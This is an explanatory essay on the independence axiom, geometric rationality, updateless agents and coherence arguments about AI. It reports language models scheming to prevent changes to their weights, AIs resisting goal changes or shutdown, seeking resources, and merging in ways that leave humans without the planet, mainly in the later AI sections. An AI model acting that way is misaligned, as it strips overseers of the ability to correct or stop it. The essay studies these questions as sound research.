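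Schwarz suggests rescuing the argument by starting with someone who cares only about money. If money pumps show that this person should maximize expected utility, any general rule of choice must give them the same advice, and expected utility maximization is plausibly the simplest rule that does. Geometric rationality can also give that advice, since it reduces to expected utility when there is only one utility function. The case against it would then depend on simplicity rather than exploitation.

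### What a past chance is worth

Bradley and Stefánsson offer a reason to stick to the plan that doesn't depend on valuing plans for their own sake. In their example, you can give something to R, or toss a coin to decide between B and G. The toss slightly reduces the value of what the winner gets, but someone who cares about spreading chances may still prefer it. But once B has won, giving the thing to R would do slightly more good, and it is too late to use the coin to be fair, so it seems you should override the result. A sophisticated agent would foresee this and never toss the coin.

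Bradley and Stefánsson respond that if chances are valuable in themselves, the toss benefited both B and G, and overriding the result would destroy that benefit, so carrying out the plan is still the best choice after the coin has landed. An agent that foresees this can be both sophisticated and resolute, which the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls wise choice.

This argument works well for Alice and Bob. The Atlanta policy is supposed to give Alice a one-in-five chance of living in the city she prefers. If the couple always moved to Boston when the job fell through, she would never have had that chance. Going to Atlanta makes the original division fair, so it isn't an example of the sunk cost fallacy.

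Resolute choice is more convincing as a defence of Garrabrant's couple than as a general defence of breaking independence. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, and together these preferences break the axiom. Suppose that someone facing the second choice can wait to learn whether they are in the 11%. If they are, they can take a certain $1 million or a gamble for $5 million with a one-in-eleven chance of nothing. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that a person who wants to avoid risk or regret should then take the certain million, even though they preferred the gamble before they knew they could wait. No past chance is worth preserving here, so Bradley and Stefánsson give up reduction and keep consequentialism.

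### Can the couple's choices make both of them worse off?

A related objection concerns harm to a group's members. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, criticizes a view that adjusts each person's expected well-being to give priority to the worse off, then adds up the results. The couple's rule has this form, because maximizing a product is equivalent to maximizing a sum of logarithms, which gives more weight to gains for people who have little.

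In a single choice, this kind of rule never picks an option that gives everyone lower expectations than another option would. Gustafsson argues that it can still recommend a sequence of choices that lowers everyone's expectations. With the trader's fee, for example, a couple that judges each step afresh ends up with 0.23 for Alice and 0.80 for Bob, although refusing both offers would have given them 0.25 and 0.82.

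An updateless couple avoids this because it applies the product to the whole sequence. It also doesn't make choices that are worse for both spouses after the news arrives. If the job has fallen through and one option now gives both spouses higher expectations than another, putting that option into the policy also raises both spouses' expectations as judged from the start, and so raises the product. This holds as long as what the couple does in one possible world has no effect on the others, and updateless agents face a stranger problem when it does.

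### Updateless agents that obey independence

The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses you $100, and one LessWrong commenter recommended keeping the money because the game was over. An updateless agent compares policies instead. Paying after tails has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, while refusing has one of zero, so the agent pays.

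This agent gives up consequentialism but still maximizes expected money, so its preferences among policies satisfy independence. Being updateless therefore doesn't force an agent to break the axiom, although updateless agents can break it without falling for the couple's money pump. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* made this point when its author treated updatelessness and violations of independence as nearly the same thing.

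The connection between the two goes back to Wei Dai's *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009). Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about where or when you are in the world. In Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives you vaccine A if you are the original and vaccine B if you are the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works.

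Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works, and each is equally likely to work. You and your copy will press the same button. If you both press A or both press B, there is a 50% chance that you both get a useless vaccine. If you both press C, one of you is certain to get the working vaccine. From inside a room, C looks like a coin flip between A and B, yet it is better than either. Dai concluded that the independence axiom doesn't make sense for this kind of uncertainty, because how good vaccine A is for you depends on what your copy gets.

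Vladimir Nesov replied that the problem affects every kind of uncertainty, since possible worlds can in effect trade with each other. For example, two agents might exist in different, equally likely possible worlds, where each can produce a little of what it wants or a lot of what the other wants. If both produce what the other wants, both do better in expectation than if each produces what it wants itself. Nesov proposed comparing whole strategies by expected utility or some similar ranking. Comparing strategies restores independence in the vaccine case. Pressing C has a 100% chance of achieving your goal and each of the other buttons has a 50% chance, so an ordinary expected-utility maximizer presses C.

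Dai said in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom* that this question helped lead to updateless decision theory, which Dai wrote up two months after the 2009 post. That version still used expected utility to handle uncertainty about mathematical facts, though Dai called this use a placeholder.

Alice and Bob break the axiom more fundamentally than the person with the vaccines does, because their choice between the two cities depends on the chance of California even when they compare whole policies. A couple that was equally updateless but maximized the average of the spouses' utilities would choose Boston whatever that chance is. Alice and Bob can act on their preferences without being exploited because they are updateless, but the preferences come from their view of fairness.

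### Maximizing long-run growth

The main example in *On The Independence Axiom* comes from ergodicity economics, not fairness. In this approach, which the physicist Ole Peters helped develop, an agent maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth. This amounts to Kelly betting when each bet multiplies wealth, and to maximizing expected wealth when each bet adds or subtracts a fixed amount. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that the agent breaks independence because its ranking of two gambles can depend on what other gambles surround them, but that it is safe from money pumps because it sticks to its long-run strategy.

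Several commenters doubted that this agent breaks the axiom at all. One argued that it has a fixed goal, high final wealth on a logarithmic scale, and bets differently in different circumstances, as an expected-utility maximizer with a logarithmic utility function would. The author replied that the two agents differ when bets add fixed amounts, since the growth maximizer then ignores risk while the logarithmic agent remains cautious. The commenter answered that this caution almost disappears when bets are small compared with wealth, and that ignoring risk when bets are large can lead to ruin, which does not maximize growth. Another commenter thought that the theory could not compare a bet that multiplies wealth with one that adds to it, in which case it breaks completeness.

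Expected-utility maximizers also stick to their plans, so sticking to a strategy doesn't settle the question either. As one commenter pointed out, Garrabrant would need to show the growth maximizer following its plan when it would choose differently if it considered its remaining options afresh. Alice and Bob do this when they turn down Boston. The essay contains no comparable case for the growth maximizer, which may be immune to money pumps simply because it obeys independence.

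## What the post means for coherence arguments about AI

People who study AI risk care about money pumps because they seem to offer a way to predict how future machines will behave. An agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes throw away things it wants. A very capable AI would presumably have stopped doing this, so it would act as if it maximized one fixed utility function. LessWrong writers call this a coherence argument. Its conclusion is worrying because a machine with one fixed goal has reason to resist anyone who tries to change the goal or switch the machine off. The argument relies on the independence axiom.

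### Yudkowsky's two pennies

The standard statement of the argument is *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argues for expected utility with examples of people defeating themselves, rather than by appealing to its use in textbooks. In one, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They pay a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, accept two more swaps for free, and end up with the mushroom slice again, having lost a penny. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy does strictly better.

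A simpler version of the Allais paradox illustrates the independence axiom. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with a 50% chance of nothing mixed into both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the $1 million option in the first choice to prefer it in the second.

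Yudkowsky uses a switch to show how these preferences can lose you money. A coin toss decides whether you get to play. If you do, position A gives you $1 million for certain and position B gives you a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, you pay a penny to move it to B because you prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the coin lands in your favor, you now prefer the certain million to the gamble, so you pay another penny to move the switch back to A. You have then spent two cents to return the switch to where it started.

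The second payment depends on the agent "having observed the coin and updated on its state", as Yudkowsky puts it. An updateless agent with the same preferences pays only the first penny, because it still judges its options from before the toss. From there, leaving the switch at B gives the 45% chance of $5 million that it paid for.

Yudkowsky offers his examples only to suggest that a theorem ought to exist. They don't show what an AI will value or that it will contain an explicit utility function. He expects that by default, barring special cases, an advanced AI will look to us at least roughly like an expected-utility maximizer if we can't catch it making circular choices.

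### Garrabrant's answer

About a month after publishing the story of Alice and Bob, Garrabrant replied to a LessWrong post that asked why discussions of AI risk focus on expected-utility maximizers. In the reply, which *On The Independence Axiom* quotes, Garrabrant wrote that "the concept of expected utility maximization is a mistake". Garrabrant meant a mistake in the theory, a much stronger claim than that humans don't have utility functions. Every argument for utility that Garrabrant knew of assumes that, once you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds where you observed something else. Garrabrant quoted Yudkowsky's sentence about updating on the coin as an example of this assumption.

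A reader objected that updateless decision theory itself requires agents to maximize expected utility. Garrabrant answered that an updateless agent could use any complete ranking of lotteries, including one that violates independence, and choose the policy whose lottery ranks highest.

Another reader asked why an agent would base its choices on worlds it can't affect. Garrabrant pointed to cases like counterfactual mugging, where what you would do after tails determines what you get after heads. Yudkowsky's switch involves no such dependence, and Garrabrant didn't claim that it does, but argued that people who reject a form of reasoning in one case need a further argument to rely on it in the other.

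Garrabrant also argued that agents that keep updating in this way are not reflectively stable: they would change how they make decisions if they could. Before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, an agent that maximizes expected money would rewrite itself to pay after tails. Alice and Bob have a similar reason to bind themselves to the Atlanta plan. Self-modification can therefore preserve a concern for fairness across possible worlds, but it wouldn't create one, because an agent that maximizes a sum gains nothing, by its own standards, by switching to maximizing a product.

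When someone asked whether machine-learning systems would be updateless, Garrabrant said no, at least probably not by the time humans lose all control. But he said systems that understand themselves and can easily modify themselves might quickly become updateless, for the same sorts of reasons people expect them to develop utility functions. His answer therefore weakens one reason to expect AI systems to obey independence, but gives little reason to expect the first dangerous ones to violate it.

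### Can an agent with one decision be incoherent?

Vladimir Nesov argued that an updateless agent chooses one policy at the start, so it makes no second decision that could be inconsistent with the first. We can only judge whether it is coherent by imagining what it would have chosen from a different set of policies. Garrabrant agreed, and found it odd that anyone had formulated updateless decision theory in terms of expected utility.

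Nesov nevertheless thought that any decision theory needs some notion of coherence, which pure updatelessness lacks. Expected utility theory, on the other hand, makes agents update when they shouldn't. Nesov concluded that neither view can be used to refute the other while both are incomplete.

Nesov's observation also helps Yudkowsky. If an agent can randomize, the policy with the largest product of expected utilities also has the largest weighted sum, for some choice of weights. Alice and Bob's choice of Boston over Atlanta fits one set of weights, and their choice of Atlanta as the fallback fits another. An observer would need to see both choices to learn that the couple has no fixed weights. If an AI chose one policy for its whole existence, an observer could describe everything it did as maximizing expected utility. Yudkowsky's prediction about how an AI will look from outside could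 then be right even though the AI's preferences violate independence.

Defenders of coherence arguments can also appeal to other theorems. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay complained that most critics know only the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Yudkowsky considers Abraham Wald's complete class theorem the real argument. Roughly, it shows that any rule for acting on observations either amounts to Bayesian updating from some starting probabilities or performs worse than one that does. The theorem compares whole rules, so it doesn't require anyone to forget the worlds that an observation excludes. But it scores each rule by its average loss in each possible state of the world, and someone who doubts that averages are the right way to judge gambles has no reason to accept that starting point.

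### Two AIs that merge

Wei Dai responded to Garrabrant's post with an example from an old mailing-list discussion about AIs that combine instead of trading or fighting. One AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the reachable universe becomes its favorite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each.

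A paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer could build a new AI that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities and hand everything over to it. If the new AI had a 90% chance of success with paperclips and an 88% chance with staples, then with equal weights it would make paperclips, for an average utility of 0.45. A coin flip between the two projects would score 0.445. The staple maximizer would foresee this and refuse to merge. Both AIs might accept the coin flip, which gives them chances of 45% and 44%, but no expected-utility maximizer strictly prefers a coin flip to both of its results. Adjusting the weights could make the new AI indifferent, but any new information about the chances of success would break the tie.

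Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge into one that is irrational by the usual standard, and that we therefore shouldn't expect that standard to constrain AIs. One reader replied that the two AIs could hand over their power, flip a coin they both trust, and only then build a successor that maximizes the winner's utility function. This seems to solve the practical problem. The pair strictly prefers a coin flip to either result, as Garrabrant's agents sometimes do, but only until the coin lands. The successor is a single ordinary maximizer that doesn't want another flip.

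Another reader asked why the staple maker should insist on a chance close to 50%, since it might accept much less if it would probably lose a war. Dai's numbers fit two AIs of roughly equal strength. In other cases, the terms of a merger would depend on what happens if talks fail. Geometric rationality leaves the same question open because it doesn't specify where to set the zero point.

### Minds made of parts

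Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, used Garrabrant's idea in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* (2024). Language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Salamon asked whether any sufficiently smart mind would end up doing this, or whether the models are imitating human predictions about AI. Salamon guessed that several simple patterns for a mind might each be stable for a time, and that expected-utility maximization is only one of them.

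Salamon tentatively offered a market economy as another example, crediting the idea to Garrabrant. Suppose some people care a lot about a possible drought and spend their money preparing for it. If the drought never comes, they have less money and influence than they would have had if nobody had expected one. What the economy produces in dry and wet years therefore depends on how likely drought seemed beforehand, just as Alice and Bob's choice of city depends on the chance of California. Yet economies become better at getting things done over time. Salamon admitted not knowing how an economy protects itself from thieves and invaders, but added that nobody has shown how an expected-utility maximizer keeps new goals from taking over parts of its mind either.

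In the comments, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit wrote that people who give up the von Neumann–Morgenstern standard tend to do so because it isn't stable when agents combine into larger ones, and cited Garrabrant and Richard Ngo. Ngo develops a related view in *Coalitional agency* (2024) and *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* (2025), which treat an agent as a coalition of smaller agents. Kulveit accepted that exploitation puts some pressure on minds to maximize expected utility, but suspected that they face more pressure from being made of parts or being part of something larger. Another commenter agreed but expected a single elegant replacement for expected utility theory rather than several equally good alternatives.

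Kulveit returned to the subject in response to Raemon's (2025) *Why Corrigibility is Hard, and Important*, which presented material on why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects AI to be so hard to control. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down. Kulveit called the von Neumann–Morgenstern framework a dead end for this problem, because it describes humans, companies and language models badly and ignores the resources that computation requires. One commenter replied that the framework's theorems are still the best available, and that discarding their conclusions is like discarding Newton's predictions because his theory has gaps. Another answered that we know when Newton's theory works but have no comparable rules for when to trust expected utility.

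Another reply did more to undermine the hope that weaker axioms would make AI safer. Its author had never seen a convincing case of a capable AI that would be corrigible if it weren't trying to avoid money pumps. The discussion was mostly about the framework as a whole, and nobody showed that giving up the independence axiom would make an AI easier to switch off.

One participant asked for a design for an intelligent agent whose goals people could change with a button, and received a proposal by Elliott Thornley that rejects completeness rather than independence. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) supports Garrabrant by arguing that none of the theorems people usually cite shows that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. Suppose you have no preference between a painting and a holiday, and adding a dollar to the painting doesn't change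 this. You might swap the painting and a dollar for the holiday, then swap the holiday for the painting alone, and lose a dollar. You can avoid this by never accepting something worse than an option you have already turned down. Thornley hopes that such gaps in preference could leave an AI with no preference about when it shuts down. Alice and Bob have no such gaps, since their formula ranks every pair of plans.

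### Would maximizers win?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended the usual standard in the discussion of Salamon's essay. Habryka thinks critics mistake it for a particular design of mind, when it is roughly a test of whether someone can exploit you. A person can be deeply unsure what they value and still refuse to pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another back. Of the assumptions Salamon listed behind the theorem, Habryka agreed only that the axioms rely on independence, and added that Garrabrant's work on it was interesting.

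If the real test is whether an agent can be exploited, though, Alice and Bob can pass it by being updateless. Habryka's test does rule out a couple that cares about lost chances when planning but stops caring about them afterwards.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that whether someone has exploited you depends on what you care about. An agent that cares only about the distant future has good reason to avoid choices that lead it back to where it started, but one that also cares about how it acts may accept a loss that looks foolish to others. We could include its way of acting in its utility function, but then almost any behavior maximizes some utility function, so we can no longer infer that the agent will seek power.

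Byrnes also asked, under *On The Independence Axiom*, whether AIs that obey independence would gain more resources in a free market than AIs that don't. If so, it might not matter much that other kinds of agent are reasonable. One reply was that the answer depends on how you measure success. If the earlier bettor with $100 and a 60% coin stakes everything in each of ten rounds, the expected wealth is about $619, but there is only a 0.6% chance of having any money left. A Kelly bettor has an expected wealth of only about $148, but will almost certainly end up richer. Both bettors obey independence, so the example compares two utility functions and doesn't answer Byrnes's question.

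Agents that others can trust might also have a competitive advantage. One commenter expected updateless agents to be better at coordinating, and Salamon suggested that a mind made of many small agents might hold together only if it treats them fairly. But Byrnes argued in the discussion of Salamon's essay that, other things being equal, AIs that care only about the distant future will have more influence over it than AIs that also care about something else. Salamon doubted that such an AI would fill the world with copies of its own values. For example, an AI that wanted only to map one branch of mathematics might do better by creating researchers who loved mathematics in general, because they would be easier to supervise. Nobody in either discussion offered evidence that obeying independence in itself helps or hurts agents in competition.

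### What a geometrically rational AI would still want

A geometrically rational AI would still have strong reasons to acquire resources. More energy, money or computing power would let it raise the expected utility of each of its goals, and so raise their product. Being switched off would usually lower that product. Salamon warned that other stable kinds of mind "might well kill us when sufficiently powerful", and Dai's example shows how. If the paperclip maker and the staple maker settle their differences with a fair coin, they treat each other well, but humans lose the planet whichever one wins.

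The product protects only the interests the AI includes in it. Suppose an AI gives paperclips 99% of the weight and human welfare 1%, and each utility equals the share of resources devoted to it. Maximizing the weighted sum means spending everything on paperclips, while maximizing the weighted product leaves 1% for people. That 1% could be an enormous amount if the AI controlled much of the universe. But an ordinary expected-utility maximizer would make the same division if its utility function were that product, so this protection doesn't require giving up independence. In either case, someone would first have to include human welfare in the formula and choose the right zero point for its utility.
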